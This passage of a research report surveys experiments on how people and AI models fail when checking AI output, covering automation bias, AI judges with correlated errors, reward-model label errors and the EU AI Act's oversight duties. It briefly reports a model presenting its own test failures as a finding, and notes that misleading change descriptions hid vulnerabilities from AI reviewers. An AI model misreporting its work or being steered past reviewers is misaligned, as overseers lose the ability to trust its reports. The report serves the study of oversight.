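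## Experiments on people who check AI advice

The court orders, reviews and reports described so far show that overseers adopt AI errors, but not how often they do so when given a wrong answer. To measure that rate, researchers have to know which answers are wrong and observe what people do with them.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, had people check AI advice on questions about contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were studying scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI models that know more than they do. Participants in both studies knew that the AI was usually, but not always, right.

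In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers. They made their own guess, discussed the question with an older OpenAI model for about seven minutes, and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right for three of the four. Half the participants began by reading two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

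Participants got 55% of the questions right before the discussion and 71% after it, a large improvement. Accepting the model's direct answer every time would have scored 75%, so questioning the model left people slightly worse off than not checking it at all. Participants who had read both arguments scored 73%, against 69% for the others, which was not a significant improvement. Those who had read both did better on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison.

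Participants in the second study could check the AI's answers against other sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer by GPT-4, and spent about 20 minutes researching it online without AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to test its answer. The list did not help, as freelancers who had it scored 73% and those without it scored 74%.

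The most worrying result is that participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. This included participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and a person who confirms a few of them may come to trust the conclusion too. A clerk who finds that a cited case exists and that its date is right could make the same mistake.

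But the web may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, so a researcher who hadn't been influenced by its answers might have got them wrong too. Only ten people, who were not part of the randomised comparison, researched the questions without seeing an AI answer. They averaged 73%, much like everyone else. Two of them scored close to 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored below 60%. Seeing GPT-4's answers may have pulled people's scores towards its own 75%, helping the weakest researchers and holding back the best, but ten people are too few to be sure.

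### Deliberately wrong advice

In these two studies, the AI made its own mistakes. Other researchers plant the mistakes, so that chance decides who sees them.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 359 people in a university laboratory seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A third of them worked alone. The others could consult ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the rest. They consulted it on just over half of the puzzles and followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. Their confidence in their answers averaged 77%, compared with 65% for people who worked alone, although about half of ChatGPT's advice was wrong.

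AI errors can still mislead people trained to check for them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three cases. These physicians listed the right diagnosis first in 76% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group.

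Long experience helps more, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all right. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Accuracy without advice | Accuracy with right advice | Accuracy with wrong advice |
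|---|---|---|---|---|
| 359 people in a laboratory | About half | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| 44 physicians trained in AI | Half, for one of the two groups | Not measured | 84.9% | 73.3%, averaged over sound and flawed advice |
| Radiologists with little experience | 12 of 50 | Not measured | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 12 of 50 | Not measured | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The physicians' result probably understates the harm from flawed advice, because their average includes three cases with sound advice. If they did as well as the other group on those three, they scored about 23 points lower than that group on the three with flawed advice. However, the trial was small, and the score covers the physicians' reasoning as well as their diagnosis.

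Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy was 60 points lower with wrong advice than with right advice, but some of that gap is the help they got from right advice. Only Shaw and Nave measured how well people did without AI advice. In their experiment, right advice raised accuracy by 25 points and wrong advice lowered it by 14, a gap of about 40 points. They also used wrong answers that many people would have given anyway, so their results may not apply to errors that nobody would make without AI, such as an invented court case.

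### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If an AI's answer biases people, an obvious remedy is to make them reach their own conclusion first. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", steps that make people think before they can accept a suggestion. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) summarizes an earlier experiment on these steps, which made people less likely to accept the AI's suggestions, whether right or wrong. People also performed best in the versions they liked and trusted least, so an institution that adopts this remedy will probably get complaints.

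Recchia's participants all guessed before they saw the AI's answer, and they still deferred to it. No group skipped the guess, so the experiments can't show whether deciding first helped. In the first study, the guesses were right only 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss, so participants had little reason to defend them. Deciding first is more likely to work for a judge who has read the briefs and noted down a tentative ruling with the authorities for it, but that takes up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

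Reading the case for both answers takes less work. Half of the participants in Recchia's first study did this, and it made them less inclined to move towards the model's answer. It also left their confidence less well matched to their accuracy, because they trusted the model less even though it was usually right.

### Explanations and sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether an AI's explanations help people spot its mistakes. In the experiment, 308 people each answered eight factual questions with help from an AI. Half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some answers came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with three links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

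The first two columns of the table give the results. The last two are calculated from them, assuming that people would behave the same way however often the AI was right.

| What came with the answer | People accepted it when right | People accepted it when wrong | Their accuracy if the AI is right half the time | Their accuracy if the AI is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
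| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Yet if the AI is right 90% of the time, people with only an explanation would be more accurate overall than people with only sources, because they would reject fewer right answers, though they would also adopt more of the AI's errors. An institution therefore has to decide whether it cares more about overall accuracy or about the errors it issues under its own name.

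People spent only about half a minute longer on wrong answers that came with links, and they opened a link for only about 28% of those answers. Even so, the links raised their average confidence on such questions from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale. All the sources in the experiment were real, so this added confidence was less dangerous than it was for Deloitte's readers.

The researchers had also picked questions that most people get wrong on their own, so people who saw no explanation or sources accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The percentages would be different for an expert.

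Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and that an explanation reduces misplaced trust only if checking it is much easier than doing the task. To test this, they had 340 people find the exit from mazes with help from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Half of them saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

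In small and medium-sized mazes, the line made no clear difference, since people could solve the maze themselves with little more effort. In the largest mazes, people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong answers, because checking whether the line crosses a wall is far easier than solving a maze with 2,500 squares. In a second experiment, people got the same route as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right". Checking the list was as hard as solving the maze, and the list helped no more than giving no explanation.

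The results on factual questions fit this account. One of the AI's explanations wrongly claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for South America. Anyone who compared the two numbers could see the mistake. People were more accurate when a wrong answer came with an explanation that contradicted itself. Most of the wrong explanations were consistent, and readers could not check them without doing research.

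A judge has to research the law to test a paragraph on why a precedent applies, so the paragraph is like the written list of directions. A link to the quoted passage is more like the highlighted line, though she may not learn from it that a later court overruled the case.

### Warnings and training

Warnings are the easiest remedy to apply and probably the weakest. Recchia's participants were clearly warned that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and still deferred to it. Every participant got the warning, so its effect is unknown, but there is reason to expect little from it, because a general warning doesn't help a checker find the errors. If an AI is right three times in four and she can't tell which answers are wrong, her best option is to accept them all.

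A warning attached to a particular passage is more useful than a general disclaimer. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments on highlighting and on general disclaimers. With highlighting, a checker may read the marked passages closely but skim the rest and miss errors there (an error of omission).

The physicians' trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse, because all 44 participants had taken the course. But the effect was still large after 20 hours of training, which is far more than most judges or auditors are likely to get. Skitka's earlier work still gives a reason to train people, since teaching them about automation bias reduced their errors of commission. Training may also help people benefit from good advice. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026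 study, cites recent work in which physicians seemed to gain more from AI when they had learned how to use it.

### Rewards, feedback and accountability

Shaw and Nave found the largest improvement when they paid people for accuracy and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. In this online experiment with 450 people, the reward was 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer. With rewards and feedback, people who consulted the AI rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% without them. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers, so they were better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious.

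With rewards and feedback, people still solved far fewer puzzles when the AI was wrong (45.5%) than when they had no AI (64.2%).

Financial incentives alone have had mixed results. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people who stood to earn money asked for AI advice less often and were more willing to override it, which made them more accurate. But AI advice still made them much less likely to admit they didn't know the answer, even when the advice was wrong. This matters for auditors because they sometimes have to report that the evidence is insufficient.

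Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, found no benefit from paying people for accuracy. They asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, and offered half of them a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. The bonus was small and hard to win, and participants weren't told which answers were wrong. The feedback may therefore have mattered more than the money in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but they tested the two together.

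Judges seldom get feedback this quickly. In *Payne*, the Supreme Court raised the order's false citations at a hearing six months after the order, and most orders are never appealed.

A cash reward is also an imperfect substitute for accountability, or having to answer to somebody for a decision. Being watched can also lead people to make worse decisions. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people who had been made to care about their image followed an AI 4.5 percentage points less often. They knew that the AI was right 85% of the time, and the answers they gave instead were right only about 25% of the time. An overseer who fears looking dependent on a machine may likewise reject good advice.

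In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, some participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they marked the AI's figure as wrong, while accepting a figure took one click. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong than the others did. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy was about the same (68%, compared with 66% for the others). Institutions often hold people to account by asking for written reasons, which could have a similar effect. If a court clerk must write a note for every citation she questions, but none for those she passes, she may question fewer. The court could remove that incentive by asking for a note in both cases, such as the page on which she found the quoted words.

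### Planted errors

An institution could also slip known errors into the material its checkers receive, count how many they catch, and remove the rest before anything goes out. This measures how often the checks work, which institutions rarely know. It might also keep people alert.

Evidence for the second benefit is weak. In Beck's experiment, the AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of the people and all right for the other half. Both groups checked the next seven equally well. But nobody told the first group that they had seen errors, and some may not have noticed. A planted error would probably work better if the checker heard about it the same day, since the immediate feedback in Shaw and Nave's experiment seems to have helped.

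The planted errors also have to resemble the ones that matter. Beck's participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules. A court that planted only invented cases would therefore learn little about how often its clerks miss real cases that do not support the point they are cited for.

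Planted errors can also put people off a useful tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), people who had seen an AI tool make one error offered an average of $0.27 to use it for a task that could earn them money, compared with $0.24 after three errors and $0.21 after five. Offering less is sensible when the errors are real, but planted errors would make the tool look worse than it is unless the institution later said which ones it had added.

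### The cost of distrust

People can also trust AI too little. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial with 50 US physicians. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the scores. Physicians who could use a language model scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group. The physicians had access to much better answers than their own and made little use of them. They may have distrusted the model or not known how to question it well.

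Medical Economics reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject found that people override algorithmic advice even after hearing that it is more accurate, and that highly trained people such as physicians are the most likely to do so.

Distrust can increase errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI answers 100 legal questions and gets 90 right. A checker can accept each answer or replace it with her own, which is right 70% of the time whether or not the AI was right. A selective checker rejects six of the ten wrong answers and nine of the 90 right ones, while a suspicious one rejects eight of the wrong answers and 36 of the right ones.

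| How she checks | Answers she replaces | AI errors she adopts | Errors of her own | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Selective | 15 | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 |
| Suspicious | 44 | 2 | 13.2 | 15.2 |
| Ignores the AI | 100 | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The suspicious checker adopts half as many AI errors as the selective one but makes almost twice as many errors in total. A checker should replace an AI answer only if it is more likely to be wrong than her own would be, which here means a chance above 30%. Among the answers they reject, 40% of the selective checker's are wrong, compared with only 18% of the suspicious checker's.

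In Beck's experiment, people who were sceptical of AI did better because they missed fewer errors. But four of the seven figures that counted towards their score were wrong, so scepticism was bound to help. It would help much less with a tool that is right 95% of the time.

The trade-off nearly disappears when the checker can look up the answer. If she replaces an AI's citation with one she found and read in a legal database, her error rate is close to zero. The suspicious checker would then be left with two errors and the selective one with four, and the only drawback of distrust would be the time it takes. An overseer should therefore be much more suspicious of an AI's citations, quotations and figures than of its judgment on a question where her own judgment is no better.

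The value of a human check also depends on whether the person has knowledge the AI lacks. Recchia and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with an AI usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better of the two, and better than either alone when the people were better. They also reanalysed a 2022 study in which people helped by an AI had outperformed both unaided people and the AI alone. On factual questions, the successful participants may have answered what they knew and deferred to the AI on the rest. That advantage shrinks as models gain knowledge, and a checker then has to rely more on consulting sources.

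### From the laboratory to courts and audits

In most of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the AI's answers were wrong, far more than a judge or auditor would normally see from a current model. Participants therefore had many chances to become wary. When errors are rare, people may check less, as Parasuraman and Manzey's work on complacency would suggest. An overseer might then miss a larger share of a smaller number of errors.

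Other differences suggest professionals should do better. Judges and auditors know their field, can consult the original documents, and risk their reputations. The task most like a judge's research was in Recchia's second study, where freelancers had 20 minutes and the internet to answer legal questions, but most judges know more law than those freelancers did. But the radiologists were experts doing a familiar task, and even the most experienced were right less than half the time when the advice was wrong.

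Some experiments include realistic time pressure. When Shaw and Nave gave people 30 seconds per puzzle, regular users of the AI solved 12% of the puzzles it got wrong, compared with 20% without a time limit. But they solved 71% of the puzzles it got right, while people under the same time pressure with no AI solved 33%. A judge with thousands of cases therefore has the most to gain from a good tool, so it is harder to persuade her to stop and check its advice.

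The way people receive advice matters too. In PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, Shaw said that showing people a supposed AI answer is different from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant. Beck's participants and the radiologists saw ready-made suggestions, so their situation was closer to that of a judge with a lawyer's draft or a partner with a junior auditor's summary than to that of the Indian judge who used an AI tool herself.

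Evidence from real workplaces is scarce and mixed. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article, cites a study of heart traces that a machine had wrongly read as showing an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment. The acceptance rate is much lower than the 80% in Shaw and Nave's first experiment, but the rate of harm is still serious.

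*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a more reassuring result from a randomised trial with real patients. The researchers looked for signs that physicians were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes, and could hardly tell from the notes which physicians had received the chatbot's help. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it does not show that the physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes, because a single wrong sentence would not make a set of notes look different.

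Those physicians also had the patient present, who could contradict the chatbot without being asked. An auditor sometimes gets a similar correction when a bank's letter doesn't match the working papers. A judge reading a draft order gets no such correction unless she opens the cited cases, so she is more like the people in the experiments, most of whom did not open the links.

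## AI models as checkers and as a source of training labels

AI models now do some of this checking, and many agent-written code changes get no other review. Models also grade other models' answers, and developers train new models on those grades. Like a human overseer, a model that checks or grades can repeat somebody else's error in its own verdict.

### False assurances and false alarms

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, tested whether AI models that audit code notice when a static analyser's output is wrong. A static analyser is a program that examines code without running it. It lists the code's risky operations, such as reading an entry from a table, and notes which safety checks the code makes first and which it lacks. Companies often give these notes to an AI model to help it find vulnerabilities, the flaws an attacker could exploit.

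The researchers took pairs of C and C++ functions from a public dataset. One version in each pair had a known vulnerability, which programmers had fixed in the other. A good auditor would call the first version vulnerable and the second safe. The models audited the same functions with no notes, with true notes or with false notes. A false assurance was a note saying that the vulnerable version contained the missing check, with a line number cited for it. A false alarm was a note saying that the fixed version lacked the check that programmers had added. The model could disprove either claim by reading the function.

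Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by only about two points, which could be chance. False notes had a larger effect, as results from the first four model configurations show. The table gives the share of correct verdicts with false notes and with true notes about the same operations.

| Model | Vulnerable code, true notes | Vulnerable code, false assurance | Fixed code, true notes | Fixed code, false alarm |
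|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With false assurances, DeepSeek's chat model missed ten vulnerabilities that it had found with true notes, and found only one that it had missed with them. False alarms made it more accurate, because it looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. DeepSeek flash and Qwen Plus called most functions vulnerable regardless of the notes, which makes them seem immune to false assurances.

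Liu and Gao then wrote down their hypothesis and tested it on seven more models. In four of them, false assurances significantly lowered the detection of vulnerabilities, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. On average, false assurances moved the seven new models' verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable", contrary to the alarms.

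When auditing, DeepSeek's chat model disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. Liu and Gao suggest that a claim that something is missing prompts a search, while a claim that it is present ends one. To test whether absence is simply harder to establish, they asked the same model only to check the notes. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could refute most false assurances but usually didn't while auditing.

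In the same test, the model also rejected 45% of the true warnings, so some of its success with false alarms came from a tendency to reject warnings of any kind.

The false notes imitated an ordinary program, so the experiment measured deference to a tool, not adoption of AI-generated errors. A model would probably treat an AI-written note the same way if it had the same format. Attackers can exploit this kind of trust. Liu and Gao cite research in which misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI reviewers.

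All eleven configurations came from Chinese companies, and nine ran with reasoning mode switched off, so the size of the effect may differ in other models.

### A separate step for checking

The researchers first tried changing the instructions. Presenting each assurance as a claim to verify raised the chat model's accuracy under false assurances from 64% to 82%. But they had chosen this wording because it scored best of four on those same functions. On new functions, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45%, which could be due to chance. Printing the cited line of code beside each note did not help, even when the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances did not help either, and it made the model miss more vulnerabilities when the notes were true.

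A separate checking step worked better. In one call, the model compared every note with the code. In the next, it audited the function using the confirmed notes and a list of the notes that the code contradicted. On functions from 300 new pairs, this raised the chat model's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, and did not reduce accuracy when the notes were true. Qwen Plus improved from 78% to 84%, but this could be chance. In earlier trials, removing the contradicted notes without telling the model helped only about half as much as listing them.

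This doubles the number of calls, and the same model does both jobs. The first call is still a real check because it goes back to the code. But if the model misunderstands the code, it may make the same mistake in both calls, so developers often use a different model.

### Shared mistakes

A different model helps less if it makes the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Mistakes were more alike between models from the same company, but accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

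Measuring similarity is harder than counting agreements, because two good models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. They would both be right 64% of the time and pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 ÷ 3), so expected agreement is about 65%. If they actually agree on 76% of questions, κ is about 0.31. κ is zero when models agree no more than expected and one when they agree completely. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option, so two models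 that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

Goel and his co-authors had nine models judge answers from 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the small Qwen model 41%.

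A model that grades without an answer key relies on its own answer. If it makes the same mistake as the model it is grading, it marks a wrong answer as right. It can also mark down a right answer to a question it would have got wrong itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found both effects when they used one model's answers to grade the others.

Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Those models are now old, and a correlation does not show that greater capability caused the similarity. But research from 2026 suggests that the problem persists.

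### Panels of AI judges

Some developers let several models vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) calculates how much independent information such a panel provides. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effective votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ). The nine models in the study came from seven families and had an average error correlation of 0.391, so the panel had 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, effective votes.

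The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine equally accurate but independent judges would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, about the same as the best single model's 71.8%.

These figures may overstate the problem. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority of 100 people. Many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

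Other researchers also found that panels of AI judges provide few effective votes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) estimated that a panel of 32 provided about two on similar tasks. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges provided 3.5, and found that using different model families or different styles of instruction did not remove the shared errors.

Choosing judges from different families can still help. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used a panel to check AI-generated product labels, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. But by Kohli's formula, even an unlimited number of judges with a correlation of 0.34 would count for only 1/0.34, or about three, independent votes, so a unanimous vote by nine judges should not be treated as nine separate confirmations. The panel in *SynthAVE* did beat every one of its members,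 while Kohli's failed to do so on two of his three datasets. A panel can also be useful when nobody knows in advance which judge is best.

### Models that judge their own work

AI models can miss obvious faults in their own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the length limit too low, so 22% of its test runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

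An AI judge may also favour its own answers. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* and found that greater capability did not reduce this bias and could make it worse.

A model that chooses its own inferior answer may be unable to tell which answer is better, rather than biased toward its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tested this by showing judges equally bad answers from other models. Judges often voted for those too, and this uncertainty accounted for about 90% of the self-preference that four well-known studies had measured. Whether the cause is bias or uncertainty, a model is a poor final checker of its own work, but if the cause is uncertainty, using another model of similar ability won't help much.

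### From a wrong label to a trained habit

When a rater adopts an error while labelling training data, the resulting model may repeat it for millions of users.

Developers often train a model by having raters compare its answers. Suppose a user asks for a program that opens files only from a folder called /safedir. Answer A checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". This is insecure, because "/safedir-private/passwords" begins that way too. Answer B compares whole folder names and avoids the problem. An unsure rater asks a chatbot, which tells her that A is simpler and, wrongly, that it is safe, so she chooses A. An AI judge with the same misconception would also choose A.

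Her choice is one of many labels from which a second model, called the reward model, learns to give each answer a score, r. The reward model estimates the chance that a rater prefers A as 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If it scored the two answers equally, it would predict 50%, and training on this label would raise A's score and lower B's. The developer then adjusts the original model to write answers that score well, so that model produces the insecure check more often. This process doesn't reveal the error unless someone tests the program with a file outside the folder.

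A single wrong label has little effect because the reward model learns from thousands, but shared mistakes matter more. In the following example with invented numbers, raters who work alone choose the insecure answer 30% of the time, and the chatbot always recommends it. The original model writes each kind of answer half the time. Training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. The best trade-off between score and penalty multiplies the odds of answer A against answer B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where r is the reward model's score. The table assumes β is 0.5.

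| Raters who copy the chatbot | Labels that favour the insecure answer | Insecure answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 16% |
| 20% | 44% | 38% |
| 40% | 58% | 66% |
| 60% | 72% | 87% |

If no raters copy the chatbot, training reduces the error even though nearly a third of the labels are wrong. Once about 29% of raters copy it, most labels mark the insecure answer as better, and training makes the error more common.

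There seems to be no recent public estimate of how many people who rate AI answers do this. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, had used a language model to summarize medical abstracts. Those workers were writing text rather than rating answers, and some may have used a model without copying its errors.

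Researchers also use AI labels openly, which makes the labels easier to check. Liu and Gao had two models label 80 of the auditors' answers, and one of the researchers then independently labelled 20 of those answers. His labels matched both models' labels on all 20.

Models do not always learn the errors in their labels. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones that were right about 79% of the time. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75% to 82.5%, surpassing that of the smaller models. They improved more when the two models had made different mistakes before training. A model can therefore resist a wrong label if it already gets the answer right, but this does not help when both models make the same mistake.

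### OpenAI's critics

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, tried to improve the labels by giving OpenAI's raters an AI critic based on GPT-4, which read an answer and commented on its faults. In the folder example, which comes from their paper, the critic spotted the insecure check.

To train the critic model, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew about at least one real bug, they could check whether a critique caught it rather than judging only by how convincing the critique sounded. Without such a check, raters may reward a critic for inventing an obscure complaint that they can't verify.

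The critic caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred AI critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The critic also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that human raters had called "flawless", so raters had been adding wrong labels even without a critic to mislead them.

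The critic also invented bugs, and longer critiques tended to contain more invented bugs. Contractors who started from its comments often kept them unchanged or deleted them, but less often added their own. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones, so human review was useful mainly for removing false complaints. A contractor who accepted an invented bug, as some did, would have marked down a correct answer.

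These results are dated, because GPT-4 is far behind current models. In the newer study of *Nature* papers, AI reviewers also found real problems that people had missed, but nearly one in five of the criticisms raised only by AI reviewers was wrong. The study did not test how many of these wrong criticisms a person working with the AI would accept.

### Checks outside the model

For some tasks, developers can test answers directly instead of asking a person or model to judge them. In the folder example, they could run both answers on "/safedir-private/passwords" and reward only the one that does not open it. Answer A would fail, no matter how many raters or AI judges preferred it.

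A formal proof can cover every case, including those nobody thought to test. The developer states in a precise language what a program must never do, and a model or a person writes a proof that the program never does it. A proof checker such as Lean, a relatively small program that applies fixed logical rules, accepts the proof only if every step follows. It rejects a wrong step even if the explanation for it is persuasive or two models with the same misconception accept it.

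The proof can be correct even if the statement it proves leaves out something the user needs. Suppose the developer defines a file as inside the folder if its address is within /safedir. A program could provably satisfy that definition and still open a symbolic link, an entry in the folder that points to a file somewhere else. Somebody therefore has to check that the statement covers what the user needs. If the same model wrote the program and the statement, it may have overlooked symbolic links in both.

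## Laws and policies that rely on a human check

Many laws and workplace policies allow AI in serious decisions only if someone reviews its output. Lawmakers usually want a person, rather than another AI model, to make the final check. This review protects people only when the reviewer actually checks the output and can tell whether it is wrong.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" systems. Some are parts of products listed in its Annex I, such as medical devices. Others are used for sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring, border control and helping judges research and apply the law. Annex III does not mention peer review, company audits or code review.

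The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much, which the article expressly calls automation bias
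- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system or stop it safely.

None of this applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the starting date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I. The Annex III duties were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that developers needed were late. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A court that buys a research tool in 2027 might therefore use it for nearly three years before Article 14 applies.

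The same regulation weakened a duty already in force. Organizations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

### Whether Article 14 would have stopped the failed checks

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that a person be able to check the output, but only for biometric identification does it require that the check actually happen. The Georgia judges, the judge in Vijayawada and Deloitte's partners were all free to reject the false text.

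| What Article 14 requires | Skipped check | Nominal check | Delegated check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers can understand the system's limits | Might help a beginner | Little effect | Might help, if they learn that AI checkers also err |
| Overseers remain aware of automation bias | Might prompt a check | Little effect | Little effect |
| Overseers can interpret the output | No effect | Might help, if the tool shows the source | No effect |
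| Overseers can override or stop the system | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Two people verify a biometric match | Would stop it, if enforced | Little effect | Would stop full delegation |

Learning about the system's limits would probably have helped the Vijayawada judge, who had never used an AI tool before, but Deloitte's consultants had training and it did not help them.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself, since people often defer to an AI even when they know it is sometimes wrong. The duty to make output interpretable is more promising, because a developer could meet it with a legal research tool that opens the cited passage beside each claim. But a developer could also try to meet it by adding explanations, which in one experiment made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

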